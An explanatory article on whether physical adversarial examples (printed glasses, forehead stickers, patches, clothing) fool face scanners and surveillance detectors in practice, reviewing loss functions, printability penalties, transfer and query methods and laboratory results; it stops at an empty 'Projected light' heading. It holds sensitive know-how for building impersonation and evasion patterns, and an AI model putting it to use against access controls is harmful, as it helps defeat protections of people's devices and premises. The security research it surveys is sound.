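# Do physical adversarial examples matter in practice for face scanners and surveillance cameras?

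## How face scanners and surveillance cameras work, and what an adversarial pattern tries to do

A physical adversarial example is an object, garment, mark or pattern of light designed by computer to make an image-recognition system err when its camera films it. Researchers have produced them since 2016 as spectacle frames, hats, stickers, make-up and clothing. Those that people wear or carry mostly target face scanners that unlock phones or open doors, and surveillance cameras whose software looks for people, or for particular people, in public places.

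Researchers disagree about whether these patterns matter outside the laboratory. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that they "can compromise a wide range of already deployed security applications". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), writing about machine-learning security in general, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers get by with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. (A gradient here is the calculation that shows which way to change each pixel to make a model err.) Both sides have little direct evidence. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), which demonstrates an attack, notes that evaluations of attacks on face recognition rarely include commercial, closed-source camera systems.

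### Digital attacks, disguises and photographs

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. A false moustache worn to fool a face scanner would qualify. Most work on physical attacks concerns a narrower category, patterns computed by a program. The program adjusts the colours of a patch, measures how a recognition model responds, and repeats this until the model fails.

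The same kind of calculation can produce a digital attack, which changes the image file itself. Wang and colleagues write a digital attack as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original picture and $\delta$ is a change to pixels anywhere in it, including the wall behind the person. Somebody standing in front of a camera has no such reach. For the physical case the formula becomes

$$x^{adv} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot p$$

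where $p$ is the pattern and $M$ is a map that equals 1 where the sticker or spectacle frame sits and 0 everywhere else. The attacker controls $p$ and nothing outside it. Even this is optimistic, because $p$ has to pass through a printer and a lens before it reaches the model. Ink cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera adds blur, glare and noise of its own. An adversarial patch is a physical adversarial example that keeps to one area and has no limit on how visible it is.

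A wig or a pair of dark glasses involves no calculation. When such a disguise works, it does so by covering or changing features that an acquaintance would also use to recognize the wearer. A computed pattern on a large pair of glasses also covers part of the face, so an experiment can easily confuse the two effects. The fair control is the same pair of glasses with a random pattern. If the scanner fails just as often with the random pattern, the calculation made no difference.

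A presentation attack means showing a biometric camera something false. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard, covers attacks at the capture device and distinguishes impostors, who want to pass as somebody else, from concealers, who want to avoid being matched to themselves. The literature on adversarial examples calls these two aims impersonation and dodging. Holding a photo of the owner up to a phone is an ordinary presentation attack. Wearing glasses frames with a computed pattern in front of that phone is both a presentation attack and a physical adversarial example. Feeding in false video behind the lens is called an injection attack and is neither of these.

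Published counts of "attacks" need some care because they can include cases that required no computation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines evasion attacks as the making of adversarial examples, and describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition as an early physical attack. But its real-world cases of evasion include a man who wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past an identity check.

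### Inside a face scanner

When someone tries to unlock a device with their face, the software first looks for a face in the frame and draws a box around it (face detection). It then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth land in standard positions (alignment). Devices that guard something valuable usually also check that a live, undisguised face is in front of the camera (presentation attack detection). This check may use depth, infrared light or movement in addition to the ordinary picture. Gilmer and colleagues mention that the iPhone X used both depth and intensity images of the face. A quality check rejects frames that are too dark, too blurred or turned too far to one side.

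A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, often 512, which researchers call an embedding or feature vector. Two photos of the same person should produce more similar lists than photos of different people. Finally, the software compares the new list with the one it stored when the owner enrolled, and accepts the face if the similarity reaches a threshold. Makers order these stages differently, and simpler products leave some out.

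Dodging can succeed at almost any of these stages. A pattern may stop the detector from finding a face, spoil the alignment, or lower the final similarity score. Impersonation requires the wearer to get through every stage, so an embedding that resembles the target's is not enough on its own. Suppose that a pattern passes the comparison in 80% of login attempts and presentation attack detection in 30%. If the two stages err independently, the pattern opens the device in 24% of attempts. Their errors may well not be independent, because the flat, saturated print that changes the similarity score could also be what triggers presentation attack detection.

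Most experiments test the embedding network alone. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that AI security researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models form part of larger pipelines. *Ghost Attack* (2026) is a recent partial exception. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects an image into the audience's view, by placing the optical trick between the face and the camera. The paper reports success against five open-source face-recognition models, three presentation attack detection algorithms and four detectors of morphed faces (images that blend two people), and claims that the attack can defeat all three kinds of check at once. That answers the objection that the next stage will detect a pattern that fools the matcher. However, these tests were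 on components, and a commercial product has its own sensor, thresholds and way of combining the stages.

### A worked example with a threshold

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

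Take an invented scanner with a threshold of 0.40, which accepts any score at or above that. The enrolled person normally scores 0.70 against their own stored face, and a stranger scores 0.05. To dodge, the enrolled person has to bring 0.70 below 0.40, so the pattern must remove more than 0.30. To impersonate, the stranger has to lift 0.05 to 0.40, so the pattern must add at least 0.35. Moving the threshold helps against one attack at the expense of the other:

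| Threshold | Dodging must remove more than | Impersonation must add at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Impersonation is harder than dodging, although the two columns look comparable in size. A dodger can move the embedding in any direction that leads away from their own stored face, while an impersonator has to move it towards one particular person. Wang and colleagues remark that methods for impersonation generally work for dodging too, but the reverse does not follow.

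The starting score also varies. In poor light and at an angle, the same person might score 0.45 without a pattern, and a dodger would then need to lower the score by only a little over 0.05. A dodging rate therefore means little without the rate at which the system fails to recognize the same person in the same spot wearing nothing unusual. For impersonation, the matching baseline is the stranger's score against the target without the pattern. Pairing two people who already look alike will make the attack look more effective.

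### Inside a surveillance camera

A surveillance camera films a whole scene, and the people in it are often too far away for a usable picture of the face. A person detector, commonly a model from the YOLO family, draws a box around each person in each frame. A tracker links the boxes across frames so that the system can follow each person as they move. If the system searches for particular people, it converts the face, or the general appearance of body and clothing, to an embedding, as a face scanner does, and compares it with a watchlist. A score above the threshold raises an alert, and in many installations a member of staff then looks at the two pictures. Many cameras do only part of this, such as counting people or recording footage that nobody searches until after an incident.

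Dodging can target the detector, because without a box the system has nothing to track and no face to crop. It can also target a later stage, either the tracker or the watchlist search. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that success on single frames is a poor guide to whether dodging works, because a system that loses a person in one frame may recover the identity over time. A person who crosses a camera's view in ten seconds, at 15 frames a second, appears in 150 frames. A shirt that hides them in 90% of frames leaves 15 in which the detector finds them, and a tracker may need only a few of those to follow the person across the gaps. The percentage alone also does not show whether the person disappears for one long stretch or the box flickers on and off, and misses tend to bunch together, for instance when the wearer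 turns away.

Attacks may also cause problems other than a missing detection box. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe some that make a tracker swap identities, so that the software follows the wrong person, and others that fill the scene with false detections and distract the staff. They add that many low-light installations use thermal cameras, alone or paired with ordinary ones. Thermal cameras record heat, so a pattern that works only through printed colour has little effect on them.

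Staff who watch the live picture can see a garish patch even when the software draws no box around its wearer. An investigator can also watch the recording later.

### One claimed identity, or a list of many

Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as a phone does when it checks for its owner. Identification searches a list of faces for a match. This difference changes what an attacker has to achieve, in opposite ways for the two aims.

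Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone must impersonate its owner, which in the worked example means the pattern must add 0.35 to the similarity score. A door terminal that searches a list of 500 employees is easier to fool, because the intruder can match any of them. The closest chance resemblance in the list might score 0.22 instead of 0.05, and the pattern then has to add only 0.18. An impersonator also needs to succeed only once, and can keep trying until the device locks or a guard notices.

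Dodging makes little sense against verification, since it would only lock people out of their own phones. It is more useful against a watchlist, but there it has to avoid a match with every photo on the list. If the police hold three photos of a person, which normally score 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55 against the camera's picture, the pattern must bring all three scores below 0.40 and keep them there for as long as the person is in view. The new embedding must also not land near anyone else on the list, or the system will still raise an alert. Some driver-licensing offices run a similar search, comparing each new photo with those of existing licence holders to catch people applying under a second name. Such an applicant has to dodge at a counter, in good light, in front of a clerk.

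Guards also affect what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, a group of people banned from a building tries to get any one member inside. Cameras look for their faces, and the guards do not know those faces but make sure that everyone's face is visible. The attacker can wear anything, as long as they still look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. In the second, the attacker must pass as a particular authorised person at a checkpoint, where a guard may compare the picture that the software returns with the person standing there. A guard who did so would catch an attacker whose spectacles fool only the software.

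### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its structure and parameters, and can calculate exactly how each change to the pattern alters the output. NIST says the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to submit pictures, see the resulting scores or yes-or-no answers, and improve the pattern step by step. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Making that many is easy against an online service, but against a locked phone each query could require another printed object and another login attempt, and phones stop accepting faces after a few failures.

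An attacker who doesn't have the target model can compute the pattern on a substitute and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. It sometimes does, and the explanation NIST reports is that different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

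Researchers who worry about these attacks accept that real attackers rarely have inside access. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) acknowledges this and presents a way to make a patch from queries alone, which it tests in physical conditions against a strong face-recognition model. Inside access is still possible, however. Raff and colleagues describe how a badly configured server left one face-recognition service's code and training data open to anyone, and they comment that basic computer security had failed first.

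### Four tests of practical importance

An attack matters in practice if it works on the deployed system, the attacker can make it without inside knowledge, it beats simpler methods, and its success does harm or, for a person seeking privacy, gives protection. Attacks meet some of these conditions but not others more often than one might expect. For example, someone who knows nothing about the software of a phone sold in shops might make glasses with a computed pattern that unlock it. If a printed photo of the owner also unlocks the phone, the phone has weak presentation attack detection, which the photo reveals more simply than the glasses do.

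Few studies test deployed systems. In their survey of 40 papers, Wang and colleagues cite 26 for physical tests in laboratory settings and four for tests on end-to-end systems in uncontrolled conditions. In the laboratory tests, experimenters photograph a person wearing the pattern and then feed the photo to an open-source model or a company's online matching service. This tests whether the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but not whether it works against the device's own camera or its check for a live face.

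Adversarial patterns have to be compared with everything else an attacker could do, and with what each option would actually require. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on experience of evaluating deployed systems, notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. At a guarded checkpoint, Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also deceives the guard. Against a street camera, an attacker could wear a hood, a cap or a medical mask. But a hood fails where guards insist on seeing faces, and a subtle pattern might have an advantage there.

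Raff and colleagues ask whether a successful attack would give the attacker what they wanted. Their example is a hat with a computed sticker that inhibits face recognition. The sticker is so obvious that it shows the wearer is hiding, and it may draw more scrutiny than a bare face would. The harm from impersonation is clearer, because it can give an attacker access to someone's bank account or a locked building. Someone who evades a watchlist may be a wanted criminal, or may simply not want a shop to know their name. In the second case, the wearer is the one at risk. If a garment works on most frames in a paper but fails in the street, the wearer will be identified, perhaps in a place they would have avoided without it.

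## How an adversarial pattern is computed and made to survive printing and filming

Computing an adversarial pattern is much like training a neural network. In training, a program shows the network many pictures and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. An attacker's program keeps the weights fixed and instead adjusts the colours of the pattern until the network's answers get worse.

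Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, did this with YOLOv2, a detector from the YOLO family. They wanted a printed square, about 40 centimetres across, that would hide whoever held it up to the camera. Their program started from random colours and worked like this:

1. Run the detector on photographs of pedestrians to get a box around each person.
2. Paste the current patch onto each person, at a fixed place in the box.
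3. Run the detector on the altered photographs and record how strongly it still registers people.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how that score would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly redder, greener or bluer. This list of numbers is the gradient.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat with other photographs.

The last step is $p \leftarrow p - \alpha g$, where $p$ is the pattern, $g$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size. For example, with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel's red value of 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes $0.60 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.58$. One such change has almost no effect, but the program changes every pixel in each round and runs many rounds.

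The detector generates the bounding boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs. Thys and colleagues add that an attacker could use footage from the targeted location, and presume that a patch made for one scene would work better there.

### The score that the program lowers

For each part of the frame, YOLOv2 proposes several boxes. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and a score for each category, such as person or car. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the person score, the objectness score and the product of the two. When they lowered the person score, alone or in the product, the detector tended to switch to another category, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. Lowering objectness alone hid the most people in their simulations.

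A detector is a harder target than a classifier, which gives one answer for a whole picture. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain that a detector usually produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap one object, and keeps the most confident. If a pattern suppresses only that box, the detector falls back on another. Their loss (the number that the program lowers) therefore counts all the candidates:

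$$L_{\text{detector}}(p) = \sum_i \max(s_i + 1,\ 0)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of candidate box $i$, and a positive score means that the detector registers a person. Scores of 2, 0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25 and 0, so the boxes most likely to reveal the wearer contribute the most. A box that scores between −1 and 0 still contributes a little, although the detector already rejects it, and scores of −1 or lower contribute nothing.

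In face recognition, the program works on the similarity between two embeddings. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, use these losses:

$$L_{\text{dodge}} = \frac{1 + \cos(f(x_p), f(x_a))}{2} \qquad L_{\text{impersonate}} = \frac{1 - \cos(f(x_p), f(x_a))}{2}$$

The function $f$ turns a photo into an embedding, $x_p$ is a photo of the attacker wearing the pattern, and $x_a$ is the stored photo: the attacker's own for dodging, the target's for impersonation. On the invented scanner from earlier, with its threshold of 0.40, a dodger whose similarity starts at 0.70 has a loss of 0.85 and must bring the loss below 0.70. An impersonator whose similarity starts at 0.05 has a loss of 0.475 and must bring it down to 0.30. The formulas don't include the threshold, so an attacker who doesn't know it can only make the loss as low as possible.

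The calculation was slightly different for the spectacle frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which attacked networks that pick a name from a fixed list. The program lowers the probability of the wearer's own name to dodge recognition, or raises the probability of one other name to impersonate that person. Zheng and colleagues object that the lists in the tests with real glasses held at most 143 names, whereas current systems compare embeddings and are trained on images of tens of thousands of people. They cite a test in which the spectacles method failed against such a system.

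### Averaging over what the camera might see

A pattern computed on one fixed picture often stops working after a small turn of the head or a change in the light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by a method called expectation over transformation, which Zheng and colleagues describe as standard for physical attacks. The program imitates many viewing conditions and lowers the average loss across them. For a patch, the formula is

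$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(A(p,x,t))\big)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a photo from the collection $X$, and $t$ is one random combination of angle, distance, lighting and blur from the range $T$ that the attacker has chosen. $A$ pastes the pattern $p$ into the photo under those conditions, $f$ is the model and $L$ is the loss. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $\arg\min$ for the pattern that makes this average smallest. The program cannot try every combination, so it draws a fresh handful at each step.

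Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, and another has 0.4 from both. The first is better for somebody who stands still and faces the camera, but the method selects the second because its average loss is lower, at 0.4 against 0.5. The method can still select a pattern that fails completely from one direction. Losses of 0.1 from three directions and 0.9 from a fourth average 0.3, which is lower than the average for a pattern with 0.4 from all four. If a surveillance camera films a person from several angles in turn, that one direction may be enough to give them away.

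Athalye and colleagues used the method to print a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos taken from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it as a turtle in two photos and as something else in the other 16. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photos. Both objects were small, and the researchers had full access to the classifier.

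A wider range of conditions requires a stronger change to the object, and Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for conditions outside the range. Their simulated camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a pedestrian who walks towards a camera from 20 metres away to 4 becomes five times as tall in the picture. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way in the simulation but always centred it on the person, and most of their failures occurred when the patch was off-centre.

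Weighting all conditions equally may also produce a poor compromise. Zheng and colleagues start with the easy conditions and gradually bring in harder ones. Each condition gets a weight of $1 - L/\lambda$, where $L$ is its current loss and $\lambda$ increases during the computation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, conditions with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When $\lambda$ reaches 1, the weights for the same losses are 0.9 and 0.6.

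All of this depends on the simulation resembling what a camera does. It seems to reproduce angles fairly well, but it reproduces colour and light less well. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) found that even their best digital imitation of a coloured lamp did not accurately predict a patch's effect.

### Printer colours, fine detail and compression

Sharif and colleagues fooled the network by altering the whole face in a digital image, changing each pixel by an average of 1.7. They found that printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as much. A subtle digital change would be lost in that error, which is one reason physical patterns are so conspicuous.

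To keep the program away from colours that a printer cannot produce, researchers add a penalty, the non-printability score. In the version of Thys and colleagues it is

$$\text{NPS}(p) = \sum_{i} \min_{c \in C} |p_i - c|$$

where $p_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $C$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce. Each pixel pays according to its distance from the nearest printable colour. Sharif and colleagues, who introduced the score, multiply the distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. Either way, a pixel that matches one of them exactly costs nothing.

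To find the set $C$, Sharif and colleagues printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. They also recorded how the printed colours differed from the requested ones, so that they could adjust their requests to get the colours they wanted. Zheng and colleagues trained a small network to predict this shift, including the part that the camera adds. Both corrections depend on the equipment used to make them, and a surveillance camera with a different sensor or a yellower street lamp shifts the colours again. Athalye and colleagues found that their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so no fixed correction would have helped. They added random colour errors to the simulated conditions, which produced a pattern that worked despite them.

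The other common penalty is for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Researchers call it total variation:

$$\text{TV}(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

For each pixel, $v$ is the difference in colour from the pixel below it and $h$ the difference from the pixel next to it, so the sum is low when neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Sharif and colleagues use the penalty because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, and because a smooth pattern looks more natural.

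Distance makes fine detail even less useful. Wu and colleagues computed a pattern of 250 by 150 pixels. If the wearer is so far away that the pattern fills only 25 by 15 pixels of the frame, each of those pixels covers 100 pixels of the pattern. Many systems then shrink the frame before the detector processes it, and video compression discards more detail. Broad patches of colour survive this better than speckles, so the smoothness penalty helps here too. Surveillance cameras normally compress their video, but neither Thys and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues list compression among the conditions they simulate.

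With both penalties, the program lowers a total of this form:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\text{NPS}(p) + \beta\,\text{TV}(p)$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the averaged detector or face loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the step size above) set the strength of the penalties. Researchers choose these weights by trial and error, because the printed pattern will not match the computed one if they are too low, and the program will have too few colours and shapes left to fool the model if they are too high.

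### Bent stickers, creased shirts and turning bodies

A sheet of card is the easiest thing to simulate because it stays flat, whereas a sticker on a forehead bends. Zheng and colleagues simulate the bend by curving the flat picture along a parabola. They also shift and rotate the picture at random, because nobody places a sticker exactly as planned. A smile changes the face around the sticker, so they photograph the attacker with different expressions and use all the photos in the computation.

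Clothing creases less predictably. Wu and colleagues use a thin-plate spline, a mathematical model of a thin sheet that bends smoothly. In this kind of simulation, the program moves a few points on the pattern by random amounts and stretches everything between them to fit. It generates new creases at every step and looks for a pattern that works across them. The distortion is still flat, however, and does not show the print disappearing round the side of the chest when the wearer turns, or an arm passing in front of it.

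For that, the program needs a three-dimensional model. Athalye and colleagues wrapped their pattern around one and rendered it from many angles. They noted that, for one fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted mix of pixels in the pattern, plus a background. In symbols, the picture is $Mx + b$, where $x$ is now the flat pattern, $M$ gives the weights that determine which parts of it appear where, and $b$ is the background. The gradient can pass through this simple formula back to the pattern. When the object turns, the program recalculates $M$ and $b$.

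Thys and colleagues suggested doing the same with a digital model of a person. Unlike a turtle, a person changes shape when walking, so the program would have to vary the body's posture and the way the fabric hangs, as well as the viewpoint. This would produce a pattern for the whole garment, part of which would be visible from the side and the back. The drawback is that each additional posture is another condition that a single pattern has to satisfy.

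### Road signs and a toaster

Two papers from 2017 helped establish these methods on simpler targets than people. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They worried that simulations would miss some physical effects, so they combined simulated changes with photos of real signs taken from various distances and angles. To decide where to put the stickers, they first used a program to alter the whole sign and looked for the areas where changes had the most effect.

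The classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the frames the researchers sampled from a moving car. But they had built the classifier themselves, and they cut the sign out of each picture by hand before giving it to the classifier. With random cropping, the rate at which the classifier misread the sign as the intended one fell to 70%. Wu and colleagues cite a test by Lu and colleagues in which common detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole scene, still recognized the altered signs reliably.

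In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a round, brightly coloured sticker that made classifiers report a toaster, and they did not try to make it subtle. In their demonstration, a classifier was 97% confident that a photo of a table showed a banana. With the sticker beside the banana, it was 99% confident that the photo showed a toaster. A photo of a real toaster, used as a control, worked much less well.

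Brown and colleagues averaged over many background photos, positions and sizes, so the sticker did not depend on one scene and an attacker did not need to know where it would lie. They pointed out that one person could compute such a sticker and share it online for others to print. This matters for practical risk because the people who use it need none of the skill that went into making it.

### When the attacker does not have the model

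An attacker without access to the target model can collect several substitute models that do the same job, add up their losses and compute one pattern against all of them. The attacker needs suitable models, training photos and computing time, but no contact with the target, so its owner gets no warning.

Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four classifiers and tested it digitally on a fifth. It could fool the fifth, but only a large patch did so reliably. When they printed a patch and tried it on another company's phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not restricted it to printable colours, which may partly explain why the effect was weak.

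Wu and colleagues made a broader digital comparison with person detectors, measuring average precision, which summarizes a detector's accuracy across all thresholds. A score of 100 is perfect, and a lower score means a more effective patch. Unlike YOLO, the detector Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them.

| Patch on the person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
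|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Computed on both | 17.5 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

The grey rectangle shows how much of the damage comes from just covering part of the body. Beyond that effect, the computed patches transfer well to other detectors. Against YOLOv3, which none of the patches had been computed on, the patch computed on YOLOv2 alone worked far better than the one computed on YOLOv2 and a second substitute. An attacker who cannot test against the target has no obvious way to know which substitute to choose.

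Thys and colleagues, by contrast, report that their YOLOv2 patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 varied photos and a loss that covers every candidate box, and either could explain the difference. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, reports that knowing the design of the target network helps an attacker significantly more than knowing which photos trained it.

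The alternative is to query the target and estimate the gradient from its outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library for testing models that includes a tool for this. In the simplest version, the attacker makes a small change to the pattern, submits the picture and notes whether the score goes up or down. A colour pattern of 250 by 150 pixels contains 112,500 numbers, so testing each one separately would take more than 100,000 queries for a single update to the pattern. Practical methods change many numbers together or search over fewer variables. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which presents a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, describes a method that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose a patch's position and texture.

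Query methods work best when the system under attack returns a similarity score. An online matching service may do so, but a door terminal only opens or stays shut. If a pattern raises an intruder's similarity from 0.05 to 0.06, a terminal with a threshold of 0.40 rejects both attempts, and the intruder can't tell that the pattern helped. Methods that need only yes-or-no answers exist, but they generally have to start from a picture the system already accepts, such as a photo of the person being impersonated. They then gradually change it into the picture the attacker wants, which is easy with an image file but very awkward with a real face.

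A person wearing an adversarial pattern cannot see the output of a surveillance camera's software. Any alert goes to a control room, and the wearer may learn of it only when a guard arrives. Physical queries are also slow and noisy. If each version takes five minutes to print and try on, 1,000 queries would take 83 hours, and a slight turn of the head between two attempts could change the score by more than the adjustment being tested. An attacker could buy the same camera and experiment at home if its software reports detections or scores to its owner, but they would still have to guess the threshold, software version and watchlist photos used at the target site.

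## Laboratory experiments on face recognition

When researchers choose the room, the camera and the model, wearing a computed pattern usually stops the model from recognizing the wearer. It can also make the model accept the wearer as a particular other person, but the success rate ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on who impersonates whom. Most attacks are less reliable against a model other than the one used to compute the pattern.

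### Printed glasses

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested their spectacle frames on three of themselves. The three stood at a fixed, unreported distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. A pair of frames cost about 22 US cents to print and covered about 6% of the cropped face. The researchers had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked because they had trained them, one on ten people and the other on 143. Both networks could already recognize the three attackers.

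Dodging worked in 97–100% of photos for five of the six pairings of wearer and network. In the sixth, a man's frames did not fool the ten-person network in any photo. Larger frames that covered 10% of the face raised his success rate to 80%. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photos, and the researchers suspect that this made the network likely to identify anyone in glasses as him.

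For impersonation, the researchers drew the targets at random:

| Network | Target | Photos identified as the target | The same, with a minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | One of the other researchers | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
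| 143 people | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column is closer to real use, because a system must require some minimum confidence to turn strangers away. Sharif and colleagues point out that one success in six might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts. But the two attacks with that success rate did not reach the minimum confidence in any photo. The minimum was not especially strict either, since the setting they chose for the larger network still let in the wrong person in 0.4% of cases.

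The physical test compared the patterned frames with bare faces, which both networks always recognized. It did not include frames with a random pattern, so the dodging results do not separate the effect of the calculated pattern from the effect of wearing something garish around the eyes.

The paper also describes a digital attack on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. The researchers added the glasses to image files instead of wearing them in front of a camera. Face++ had trained a ten-person model on their photos, and for each query it returned the three likeliest names with confidence scores. Using this feedback, the program succeeded at impersonation for all four combinations of attacker and target, averaging 25 to 134 queries each. It started from 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, so the combination that needed only 25 queries may have succeeded mostly by luck. For dodging,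 the researchers found that randomly coloured glasses immediately worked on several images, and they did not pursue it further. This suggests that some dodging requires no calculation, but the physical test did not include randomly coloured glasses as a control.

A later paper from the same group, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), reports frames that are more robust and less conspicuous.

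### Forehead stickers

Zheng and colleagues chose a harder target, the open-source model ArcFace, which compares embeddings. They had full access to the model. Ten people each wore a 13 by 5.8 centimetre sticker on their forehead and sat 50 centimetres from the camera. A ring light provided three levels of brightness, and the camera moved along a rail to film each face from up to 5 degrees to either side.

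The study reports similarity scores instead of success rates, because a success rate depends on the threshold for a match. In normal light and with a neutral expression, the sticker lowered the wearers' average similarity to their own stored photo from 0.92 to 0.31. It raised their average similarity to a randomly chosen target from 0.09 to 0.30. Based on the individual scores, at a threshold of 0.30, five of the ten wearers would have dodged recognition and five would have passed as their target. At 0.40, nine would have dodged recognition and two would have passed as their target.

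Facial expressions also affected the similarity scores. Even without a sticker, one participant's score fell from 0.83 with a neutral expression to 0.66 with a sad one. Another participant wore a sticker computed only from neutral photos. Opening their mouth raised the score from 0.50 to 0.65, which would have been enough for ArcFace to recognize them at any threshold up to 0.65. When the sticker was computed using other expressions as well, the open-mouth score fell to 0.54.

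The impersonation stickers lost about half their effect on other models. They increased the similarity by 0.21 on ArcFace, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three models that the program had not used. Zheng and colleagues call the performance of current attacks far from satisfactory, even though they did not try to make the sticker inconspicuous.

### A patch made without access to the model's gradients

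*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* describes a forehead patch, called GaP, that a program computes using only similarity scores. The program starts with a blank patch and tries a batch of random grey blobs on it. It keeps the blob that lowers ArcFace's similarity score the most, then tries another batch. The whole process takes about 10,000 queries. The paper notes that the free version of Microsoft's face service allows 20 requests a minute, so the process would take a little over eight hours at that rate. The finished patch is meant to work on anybody's forehead.

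The physical test covered ten people and two models. Each person walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and then outdoors in daylight, turning their head by up to 15 degrees. The paper's limitations section describes the test as indoor only, which contradicts its results. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63–72% of frames. FaceNet, an older model that the program had never queried, did so in 92–99%.

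It is odd for a patch to work better on a model it was not made for. The paper's digital tests, on pairs of photos of the same person, offer an explanation:

| On the forehead | ArcFace fails to match | FaceNet fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle without a computed pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the effect against ArcFace comes from the calculation, but most of the effect against FaceNet could come from sticking any piece of unfamiliar skin on the forehead. The paper reports no such controls for the physical test, and no error rate for the same ten people without a patch, so the 92–99% may be due more to FaceNet than to GaP. The ArcFace result is more convincing, and it makes the ArcFace results of Zheng and colleagues easier to believe despite their lack of a blank-sticker test.

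Even so, ArcFace still identified the wearer in more than a quarter of frames, which would give a watchlist search many chances in a one-minute video. The patch's effect also depends on its position. In digital tests, removing its lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect.

### Projected light

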